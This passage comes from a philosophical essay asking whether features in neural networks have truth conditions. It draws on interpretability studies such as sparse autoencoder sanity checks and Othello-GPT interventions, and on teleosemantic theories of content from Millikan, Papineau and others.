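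Such a feature covaries with a word about as well as many features of a trained network do. If covariation were enough for content, a network with random weights, which produces gibberish, would contain thousands of states with true or false content about its input. One could accept this implausible conclusion to defend the view that covariation is enough, but hardly anyone holds that view.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary and left the network unchanged. Some of their baselines fixed the dictionary's directions at random, others fixed the patterns that activate each direction at random, and the mildest let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. In Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.87 against the trained dictionaries' 0.90 on how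 well labels predicted activation, 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features could classify texts by topic, sentiment and the like, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. This is partly because the dictionary had 73,728 directions, so some will line up with almost any category by luck.

These numbers need care because the best matches on labels and on editing came from the mildest restriction, which required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Under that restriction, a direction can still gain a component of up to 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to its starting point, so training has plenty of room to change it. Dictionaries with entirely fixed directions did worse at editing, scoring about 0.57 to 0.62.

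In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space to test whether sparse autoencoders could find those directions. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them the most common, and the best recovered 43 percent. A dictionary can therefore describe activations fairly well using features that have little to do with how the activations arose.

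### Maps that fit any algorithm

Some researchers go beyond decoding and ask whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations such that changing the activations alters the output as the algorithm predicts. Intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe's score, but the choice of map raises the same worry as the choice of probe.

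In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The theorem's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all inputs distinct and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. They argue that real networks come close to meeting both.

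Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and a second sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which is whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers trained a map to locate this variable in the activations, transplanted its value from one sentence to another, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. With a flexible map, the answer changed accordingly 100 percent of the time in Pythia models with random weights.

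A flexible map can do this because the map itself can compute the answer. If the activations preserve the whole sentence in scrambled form, the map can decode the sentence, compute who is giving, and select an activation that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, such as the circles for days of the week. If they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for, and nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

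Philosophers of computation have faced an older version of this problem. If a physical system performs a computation whenever some mapping links its states to those of the computation, then almost everything computes almost anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts how such triviality arguments led David Chalmers and others to require that the system's parts and their causal relations match those of the computation. The paper adds that loose standards for mappings also allow too many claims about representation, since what a state represents depends partly on its role in the algorithm.

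### What the labels are answerable to

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the goal of interpretability as explaining "what an internal state means in a way that can be verified". The usual scores for labels only verify how well a label predicts when its feature activates. For example, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model a feature's label and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and counted how often the model correctly guessed which ones did. Any mismatch counts as an error in the label, so no result could show that the feature had got something wrong.

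This is reasonable if a label is a researcher's hypothesis about when a feature is active. But even as hypotheses, many labels are doubtful. *DECODE* (2026), which studies failures in automatic labelling, notes that the language models that write the labels are prone to giving unfaithful explanations. It also describes cases where a dictionary splits a concept arbitrarily, so that two features respond to different subsets of mathematical terms that have no discernible difference. "Mathematics" is then too broad a label for either feature, and there may be no short, accurate label.

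Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested feature labels on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Converting between the two is mechanical, so a researcher can change the script without changing the language, wording or meaning. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. From a public catalogue of the model's features, Karne selected those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing meaning rather than style or language. Such a label implies that the feature should also respond to the same meaning in Serbian. The features failed to activate on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The labels did not indicate these failures. Karne notes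 that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that respond to English. This bias does not affect the comparison between scripts.

Karne concludes that the labels reflect how features behave on the languages and scripts a model has seen most, rather than the concept itself. But there are two ways to describe such a feature. It may be about violence, in which case it makes an error when it stays inactive on violence described in Serbian Cyrillic. Or it may be about violence as described in widely used languages, in which case its inactivity is not an error and the label is too broad. Testing more sentences in more languages would show more precisely when the feature is active, but it could not decide between the two descriptions, because both fit every activation.

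*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal pattern that affects behaviour, and networks obviously have those. In the relational sense, a representation stands for some aspect of a target system. Duede accepts that a whole network represents its target in the relational sense, because people take its inputs and outputs to denote states of that target, but finds no good evidence that its units or layers stand for individual aspects of it. Researchers have since labelled millions of features, but plausible labels alone don't provide that evidence, because a random network yields them too.

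### What training adds

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained networks, but not in the random ones. The researchers say that sparse autoencoders may well capture something in trained networks that random ones lack and that the usual scores do not measure. They also cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which trained networks did considerably better than random ones. Karne found that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39 percent of their active features on average, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences, even though the paraphrases had no script or wording in common.

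Limiting the complexity of the maps also reveals the difference. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network, and that these maps improved during training roughly as the network did. A flexible map did badly on names that were not in its training data. The researchers say the result for linear maps inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally.

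Training does not add information about the input. A network computes its activations from the text, so by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, they cannot carry more information about the topic of a passage than the passage itself does. An untrained network may preserve nearly all of it. Training can, however, gather the information into a form that is easy to read, so that one direction carries 0.27 bits about rain where previously no single direction carried more than a trace. Linear probes are convenient for researchers, but they also resemble many of the network's own components, which begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. Later layers can therefore easily read what a linear probe can.

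Suppose that further training improves the rain feature until it is active on 99 percent of the passages about rain and 0.1 percent of the others. It now carries about 0.45 of the available 0.47 bits, and fewer than one in a hundred of its activations occur without rain. If covariation gave no ground for calling the original 45 activations without rain mistakes, it gives none for calling the remaining one a mistake, so the improvement is not a step towards content. Being easy to read does not give the feature content either. A tree's rings are easier to count than the chemistry of its wood is to analyse, but that does not make the rings true or false.

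Yet a tree has no later layers that take in its rings, and no training process arranged the rings so that something else could respond to them. A defender of content can therefore treat linear structure as evidence that the network can use the information and that training put it there for a reason. This evidence is far from conclusive, because Ravichander and colleagues could read tense just as easily from networks whose task did not require it. And if either fact gives a feature truth conditions, they come from how the network uses the feature or how the feature came about, and the probe's score is only evidence of that use or history.

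## Does a feature acquire content by being used?

A probe reads a network's features from outside, but the network also computes with them, and many philosophers think that a feature must be used in this way to represent anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't be evidence that the pond represents the word, because nothing suggests that the pond uses the ripples. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes as they would expect from its label.

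### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the Othello network mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the network learned to predict the next square without being given the board, the disc colours or the rules.

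After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, removing a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate on unseen games was 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes for these labels did poorly. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer of the trained network, and on about 25 percent in a network with random weights. But as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the network might have kept only a record of the moves. A flexible probe that had learned the rules could then have computed the board from that record itself.

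The researchers therefore intervened on the network's features. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row hold a disc belonging to the player to move, an opponent's disc, and nothing. The player may move to the empty square because this would trap the opponent's disc. If the middle disc were the player's own, the move would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction. So if the network uses its board features to predict moves, changing the middle square's feature from the opponent's disc to the player's should lower the predicted probability of this move.

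Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and repeated this in each later layer. They had to repeat it because later layers also use the unaltered activations from earlier moves. In one game they illustrate, the next layer restored the original disc after the first change.

To measure the effect, they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised what follows such positions, because no legal game contains them.

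In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) simplified the intervention. They used the more accurate linear probe described earlier, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This reduced average errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

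The simpler method also addresses a worry about interventions. Sutter and colleagues got the right answers out of random networks by using maps flexible enough to do the computing themselves. Adding a fixed direction for one square can't do the computing, because the direction is the same whatever is on the other 63 squares, and which moves become legal depends on those squares. The network has to compute that part.

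But the network does not always need the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler shortcuts once few squares are empty. Changing a disc late in the game still changes the moves, though, and reduces the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

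Other networks, including larger ones, also learn board features. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board from the models' activations without supervision, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features. This is further evidence that the features covary with the board, but the evidence that a network uses them still comes from the interventions.

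If use gives any feature truth conditions, it should give them to the Othello feature labelled "there is a black disc on E4". Unlike "Golden Gate Bridge", this label could be true or false, so a probe for it decodes what *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls propositional content.

### Interventions on language models

Researchers have used similar methods on language for years. Millière and Buckner describe a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations associated with whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When they modified those activations, the model became better at choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues later tested whether BERT uses information about where relative clauses begin and end. They shifted its activations so that their probes classified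 a word inside such a clause as outside it, or the reverse. The model's choice of verb form then changed as linguistic theory predicts.

The transplants from 2025 and 2026 described earlier gave similar but less consistent results. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps worked almost perfectly only once the Pythia model was fully trained, and only some of the reasoning states from Llama and Qwen models worked when transplanted into other runs.

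This kind of evidence can show whether a network uses a feature, which probes cannot. For example, an intervention could show whether tense affected the outputs of the networks that Ravichander and colleagues probed. If changing the tense feature had no effect, there would be little reason to think that the networks represent tense, however well a probe could read it.

### Harding's criteria

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activation represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Millière and Buckner attribute the same requirements to mainstream philosophical theories of representation, and point out that standard probes test only whether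 the pattern carries the information.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by intervening on it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) describes Harding's proposal that researchers stipulate a task and a measure of performance, then alter the activations and check whether performance gets worse. The Othello features pass this test about as clearly as any feature could.

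Altering a feature by intervention does not by itself show that the feature misrepresents. When Nanda and colleagues add the "mine" direction for a square that holds an opponent's disc, the feature no longer matches the actual game, and the network starts to predict illegal moves. Its predictions are almost perfect for the altered board, although some are mistakes in the actual game. They compared the predictions with the altered board because they wanted to know whether the network responds to the feature. The altered feature is false only if it ought to match the actual game, and the experiment does not establish that.

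*Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, describes two other ways to make error possible. One is to assume that the system has a task, which sets a standard that its states can fail to meet. The other is to assume that information is usable only in a certain format, such as one that a linear decoder can read. Even the best linear decoder will sometimes be wrong, and one could call those cases misrepresentations.

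Othello-GPT shows the problem with relying on format, because how often its activations count as misrepresenting the board depends on which labels we use. If we judge by the best linear decoders, the same activations would misrepresent about a quarter of the squares under the labels "black", "white" and "empty", but almost none under "mine", "yours" and "empty".

Use gives some reason to prefer the labels "mine" and "yours", because with these labels, adding one direction for a square has the predicted effect whichever colour is to move. But this does not explain why the few remaining mismatches would be errors. When the feature has the value "mine" for an opponent's disc, later layers respond as they do whenever it has that value, whether the mismatch is a mistake or an exception to the label, like the garden sprinklers that activated the rain feature.

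Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not include misrepresentation among the criteria, and gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

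Yetman deliberately does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always misaligns a map of Toronto will get lost as reliably as someone who aligns it correctly will arrive, and both are using a map of Toronto. This seems right about maps, but people made the map to show the streets of Toronto, so it was accurate or inaccurate before anyone used it. Nobody made a feature to show something in this way, so if failed uses count as much as successful ones, a feature's use gives no reason to call some of its states accurate and others inaccurate.

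### The thermostat and the job description challenge

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms and straightens as it cools, which opens and closes the circuit that runs the furnace. It therefore covaries with the temperature, and the furnace depends on it. Intervening on the strip also has much the same kind of effect as intervening on the Othello features. If someone in a warm room pushes the strip into the position it has in a cold one, the furnace comes on. This confirms that the thermostat uses the strip, but it hardly shows that the strip now misrepresents the temperature.

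The strip even seems to meet Yetman's conditions, since it carries information about the temperature and enables the thermostat to keep a room warm in varied weather. One could accept that the strip represents the temperature in this sense, but so could Hutto and Myin, because the conditions do not mention truth or accuracy.

Enactivists therefore reply to the appeal to use that it shows only that a feature covaries with something and has effects. Hutto and Myin had already told Colombo much the same about manipulating neural states. The features for the Othello board covary with the discs, and their effects on later layers make some moves more probable than others. This describes the experiments without mentioning content, just as Hutto and Myin describe how a cricket finds its mate. It doesn't settle whether such a description would leave out something that an explanation needs.

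Complexity does not obviously give a feature content, though a defender of content might object that the network combines 64 squares to determine which moves are legal, whereas a thermostat responds to one quantity. In an old railway signal box, metal bars connect the levers and stop the signalman from pulling any lever that would put two trains on the same track. Which levers can move depends on the positions of the others, much as the legal moves depend on the whole board, and someone who shifted a bar by hand would change which levers could move. We might well say that a lever in the wrong position falsely shows the line to be clear, but we would say so because engineers built the mechanism to match the track, not because it is complicated.

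William Ramsey raises a related problem, which he calls the job description challenge. Marco Facchin explains in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that a representation must be about something and must also do a recognisable job as a representation within the system. Ramsey argues that receptors, states that respond reliably to some condition, don't do such a job because they merely relay causes. For example, the position of a gun's firing pin covaries with the trigger's, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason, but it only passes the movement on.

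Ramsey thinks that neural network researchers have ignored this distinction. He complains, in a passage that Yetman quotes, that they now treat practically any causal intermediary between a network's input and output as a representation, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook".

Ramsey's challenge differs from the hard problem of content. Facchin allows that a theory such as Dretske's can give accuracy conditions even to a firing pin, because the pin was included to indicate what the trigger is doing. On this view, the pin has content but does not do the job of a representation. Hutto and Myin would deny that it has content. Even if a feature did a much more sophisticated job than a firing pin, they would still ask what makes any of its states true or false.

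### Features arranged like a map

The usual way to answer Ramsey is to find internal states that work like a map. Such states would have the structural similarity, or structural correspondence, that Miłkowski emphasises. One can pair points on a map with places so that relations between the points match relations between the places. The matching relations can differ in kind. For instance, a larger projection in a row of activations might correspond to a place further north.

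Williams reviews several reports of such correspondences in language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models and found directions that order places by location and events by date. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard space of perceived colours. The two matched modestly but significantly, and words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

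A correspondence alone means little, because correspondences are so common. Suppose that the projections for Cairo, Rome and Oslo onto some direction are 3.0, 4.2 and 6.0. These match the cities' latitudes, about 30, 42 and 60 degrees north, in both order and spacing, but they match the prices of three shirts at $30, $42 and $60 equally well. If only the order has to match, any three different numbers will correspond to any other three. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a problem of this kind for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928.

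Structure alone does not explain error, even though a map can put a city in the wrong place. If the projection for Oslo were 3.5, it would fall between those for Cairo and Rome, which is the wrong order for latitude but the correct alphabetical order. This arrangement contains an error only if the direction ought to correspond to latitude, and the arrangement does not determine whether it should.

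Williams therefore thinks that a correspondence matters only when the system exploits it, and draws on Nicholas Shea to set two conditions for exploitation. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might correspond to something in the environment, but no process in the brain takes differences in shade as input. Second, the degree of correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

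As evidence of sensitivity, Williams cites Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024). When a model correctly answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers add a vector to its activations. Without this vector, the model would output "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it answered Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. Often the vector only moved the right capital up the ranking of possible answers, and in 37 percent of cases it had no effect.

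Williams speculates that a model might calculate the offset between its activations for France and Paris and apply the same offset to Poland. The relation between two activations would then affect the output, as exploitation requires.

As for success, Williams discusses a 2023 study in which Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved each city's activations toward or away from the values that matched its real coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped a little.

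This is suggestive, but the researchers did not compare geography with any rival structure. The models might instead depend on patterns in how people use place names, which would resemble geography because people tend to mention nearby places together. Williams proposes altering the activations to fit each structure separately and seeing which change improves performance more. Pairs such as Australia and Sydney could help distinguish the two structures, because people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

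Such an experiment could rule out many of a feature's accidental correspondences. But its result would depend on what counts as good performance. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against real geography, although both models had learned only to predict text. For Williams, the standard of success comes from a system's history, specifically from what evolution or training stabilised. A structural correspondence can help a system meet that standard but does not create it.

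### Are maps only relays?

Facchin argues that structural representations fail Ramsey's challenge just as receptors do. The argument addresses Paweł Gładziejewski's account, which Facchin considers the most demanding one available. According to Gładziejewski, a structural representation must resemble its target in structure, and the system must exploit the resemblance to guide its actions. The system must also be able to use the representation without causal contact with the target, as one can plan a trip with a map at home, and to detect errors in the representation. Facchin tries to show that receptors can meet all four conditions.

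The thermostat's strip bends further as the room gets hotter, so its positions are ordered in the same way as the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had argued that a receptor like this doesn't exploit that order. If the strip's positions came in some other order, the thermostat would still work, provided each position triggered the right response. Facchin replies that the order in time does matter, because if a room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip has to take the corresponding positions in the same sequence, or the furnace will run at the wrong times.

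For the other conditions, Facchin describes some simple robots and an imaginary smoke detector. The detector hangs from a ceiling in a place where fires also produce heavy, toxic smoke that stays near the floor. Its designers want the alarm to continue until this smoke has gone, so they add a capacitor that stores charge during a fire and slowly releases it afterwards. A longer fire produces more heavy smoke and more charge, so the charge covaries with smoke that the device never touches. The designers also add a timer and a heat sensor, which switch the alarm off if no heat accompanies the apparent fire. According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all of Gładziejewski's conditions, yet it works only as a battery that keeps the alarm ringing.

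The weakest part of this argument is the claim about time. If the strip is in the right position at every moment, it takes its positions in the right sequence, so the correspondence in time adds nothing to ordinary covariation. The thermostat also never compares one position with another. One could require some later process to take the relation between states as its input. A language model that worked as Williams speculates would meet this requirement, but a thermostat would not.

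But this stricter requirement would not exclude all relays. Some solar water heaters have a controller that compares the temperatures of the roof panel and the tank, and runs a pump when the panel is hotter. The controller responds to a relation between two internal states, but if the thermostat's strip has no truth conditions, it is hard to see why these states would. Sensitivity to relations makes a system more like a map reader, but it doesn't settle whether the system's states can be accurate or inaccurate.

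Facchin also denies that the link between accuracy and success is enough to make something a representation. The more closely a firing pin's position follows the trigger's, the more reliably the gun fires when it should. This correspondence explains the gun's success, but few people would call a gun a representational system. The example also counts against treating Williams's conditions as sufficient, although the pin is a very poor map because it has only two positions.

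Critics can reply that the capacitor is a simple representation, or that Ramsey's test must be too strict if even maps in the brain fail it. Facchin answers that the timer and sensor do not change how the capacitor itself works, and that other kinds of representation may still pass the test. Facchin admits that much of this dispute depends on intuitions about guns and batteries. Someone who does not share those intuitions can accept that representation is very common.

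The hard problem does not depend on these intuitions. Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. Suppose that in one of those cases the feature for some square has the value "mine" although the disc is the opponent's, and that changing it to "yours" makes the prediction legal. That would show that the feature caused the illegal prediction, and we would naturally say that the feature was wrong and misled the rest of the network.

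Yet the later layers responded to the feature as they always do, and the prediction followed from the activations and the weights. The outcome is a failure only if the network is supposed to predict legal moves, and the feature is wrong only if it is supposed to match the disc. The feature's current use and its place in a larger structure don't explain why it should match the disc. The training that produced the feature might explain this, if it selected for keeping track of the board.

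## How could a history of selection turn covariation into truth conditions?

In the 1980s, philosophers developed the idea that a history of selection can make a state right or wrong, with animals and people in mind. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske published some of the first such theories, which are called teleosemantics. Teleosemanticists try to derive the difference between true and false from the difference between a trait that does its job and one that fails to, so they have to explain what gives a trait a job when nobody assigned it one.

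### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain this difference by appeal to history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped them survive and reproduce, whereas the noise did not help them. Pumping is the heart's selected effect, and producing that effect is its proper function. According to Karen Neander's influential definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a trait's proper function is to do whatever earlier traits of its type did that raised their owners' fitness and so led natural selection to favour the genes responsible for the trait.

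Because the function comes from the history of the type, an individual can have it without being able to perform it. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin. A gland too damaged to secrete any still has this function and so is malfunctioning, whereas a kidney that secretes no melatonin is not malfunctioning. A theory that defined a part's function by what the part currently does would imply that the damaged gland had lost this function.

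Even a healthy trait may perform its function only rarely. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilisation is still their function, since the rare successes explain why males produce them.

The norm involved is thin. If a biologist says that a gland is supposed to secrete melatonin, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything. Teleosemanticists are content with this, because a naturalist would find nothing suspect in a norm that amounts to a fact about ancestry.

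### From failure to falsehood

A damaged gland fails to do its job, but it isn't false. Teleosemanticists try to explain how some failures can be falsehoods by looking at states whose job is to guide a response. Papineau's example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call.

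In Papineau's general recipe, a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the biological purpose of responding is to achieve some end E. The truth condition of R is whatever condition C will ensure that B brings about E. If R is a monkey's eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. If a monkey gives the call because of a fast-moving cloud, C does not hold and the call is false.

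The truth condition depends on how the hearers respond, not on what usually prompts the caller. If looking up needlessly reduces a monkey's fitness by one unit, overlooking an eagle reduces it by 500, and looking up always averts the danger, then calling is beneficial on average whenever the chance of an eagle is greater than about 1 in 500. Selection could therefore produce monkeys whose eagle calls are nearly always false. A theory based on covariation would imply that the call means something like "eagle, cloud or aeroplane". On Papineau's theory it means "eagle", because only the occasions with an eagle explain why the monkeys have the call.

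According to Papineau, a monkey interprets the call as a warning about eagles just by doing what is appropriate when there is an eagle. This requires no further thoughts, so on his view the theory can explain the call's content without assuming that the hearers already understand it. The same account can apply inside a single animal, where the visual system produces a state and the motor system responds to it.

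### Adding a function to covariation

Teleosemanticists disagree about how function and covariation fit together. Dretske began with a strict form of covariation, which he called indication. A state indicates that something is so only if, given certain background conditions, the state guarantees it. A state can't indicate what is not the case, so error is possible only because the state has the function of indicating. Miłkowski took this to solve the hard problem.

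Dretske applied this idea to ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, they misrepresent in this case. But Dretske hesitated, because one could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still did correctly.

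Neander's theory uses causation instead of indication. If selection favoured a visual system for entering a certain state in response to red things, the system has the function of doing so, and the state represents red. The state misrepresents when something that isn't red produces it, as may happen in some colour illusions. Both theories begin with a relation that smoke and tree rings also have to the world, and use function to explain how a state can misrepresent.

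### What a bee's dance is supposed to match

Millikan's theory starts from communication: every representation passes between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has adapted to cooperate with each other. One of her favourite examples is the honey bee. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and does a dance with a straight stretch in the middle, called the waggle run. The run's angle from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food, and the run lasts longer when the food is further away. If, for simplicity, one second of waggling stands for one kilometre, a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical sends the other bees two kilometres in a direction 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

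Millikan finds the truth condition of the dance by looking at past occasions when following such dances fed the colony, and so helped to preserve both the dancing and the following. The bees succeeded on those occasions because there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance. She calls this kind of correspondence a mapping relation. It follows a rule that covers a whole family of signals, so that turning the dance by ten degrees turns the corresponding direction by ten degrees. The rule therefore gives a truth condition even to a dance no bee has performed before.

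Dances also covary with nectar, but what a dance covaries with can differ from what it represents. Suppose a pesticide makes every forager in a region waggle for half a second too long. Two-second runs now covary with nectar at 1.5 kilometres, and a researcher who noticed this could use them to find it. The other bees still fly two kilometres, because the response they evolved through selection has not changed. On Millikan's theory these dances are false, however regular the new pattern becomes, at least until selection adapts the bees to it. The old pattern only had to hold often enough for the consumers to benefit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

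### Norms of success and norms of truth

Hutto and Myin call teleosemantics the best available theory for anyone who hopes to naturalise intentionality, the directedness of minds at things. They also agree that correspondences between an organism's states and states of its environment explain why its behaviour succeeds other than by accident. But they deny that these correspondences amount to truth. In their words, "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy."

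One way to support this denial is to find cases in which truth and biological success do not coincide. Papineau discusses several, in reply to critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge. The vervets imagined above are not such a case, even though they would do well with eagle calls that were nearly always false. No monkey gains anything by looking up at a cloud, so the call performs its function only when it is true. In another case, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, falsely believing that it holds water, and happens to find a pool to drink from on the way. Papineau replies that the belief still failed to perform its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. He compares this to a case in which camouflage saves an insect from a bird, not by hiding the insect but by delighting a child whose laughter scares the bird away.

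Beliefs that help people because they are false are harder for teleosemantics to explain. Most psychologically healthy people are said to overrate their social standing, and Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that they evolved to do so because it keeps them enterprising. He answers that such a belief has two functions, raising morale and guiding action, and that only the second determines its truth condition. For example, someone who acts on the belief by entering a popularity contest to win $100 will be disappointed unless it is true. This answer is reasonable, but it means that biological benefit in general does not fix truth conditions. A teleosemanticist has to explain why only the benefits of guiding behaviour do.

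Hutto and Myin's main objection, which doesn't depend on such cases, is that one can explain everything the bees do, including their mistakes, without mentioning truth. When bees follow a dance to an empty field, the dance has failed to guide them to nectar, much as the damaged gland failed to secrete melatonin. On their view, calling the dance false as well adds nothing to the explanation.

They also point out that if content depends on ancestry, it cannot cause what an animal does now. It can help explain why the animal has a certain mechanism, but not how the mechanism works. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, particles collide by coincidence and form a perfect physical duplicate of a man. This Swampman talks and behaves just as the man would, but he has no history of selection, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that none of his thoughts is true or false. Many people find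 this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases are a poor guide to what content is, just as they would have been a poor way to find out that water is H₂O. Others, including Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini, have proposed accounts of function that depend less on the past, or not at all.

The Swampman objection applies to Hutto and Myin as well as to Millikan. The directedness they attribute to basic minds also comes from a history of selection, so Swampman would lack it too, and this directedness cannot be among the present causes of behaviour either.

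### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin's own theory, which they call teleosemiotics, is teleosemantics "stripped of its semantic ambitions". It keeps the selected effects, proper functions and correspondences. According to this theory, bees that follow a dance are directed at nectar because selection adapted them to reach it, and they can miss it. But nothing in the bees describes the nectar or its location. This directedness is Ur-intentionality, which has a target and can fail but has no truth or accuracy conditions. Evan Thompson notes in his review of Hutto and Myin's second book that Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed much the same idea in 2006, though he didn't call it teleosemiotics.

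Hutto and Myin need Ur-intentionality to explain how content first arose, but the position is hard to defend. If directedness is only a mechanism and its history, a sceptic may ask why it deserves a name that suggests a mind. If it also includes a standard by which the bees can be wrong about where the nectar is, it begins to look like an accuracy condition.

Thompson, himself an enactivist, objects to Hutto and Myin's reliance on selection. Enactivists of his kind have long argued that selection cannot account even for biological norms, which they explain by the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves. He complains that Hutto and Myin do not consider these arguments. If the arguments are sound, proper functions are the wrong basis for both Ur-intentionality and truth conditions, and the objection applies to Millikan's theory as well as to Hutto and Myin's.

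### Mann and Pain's reply

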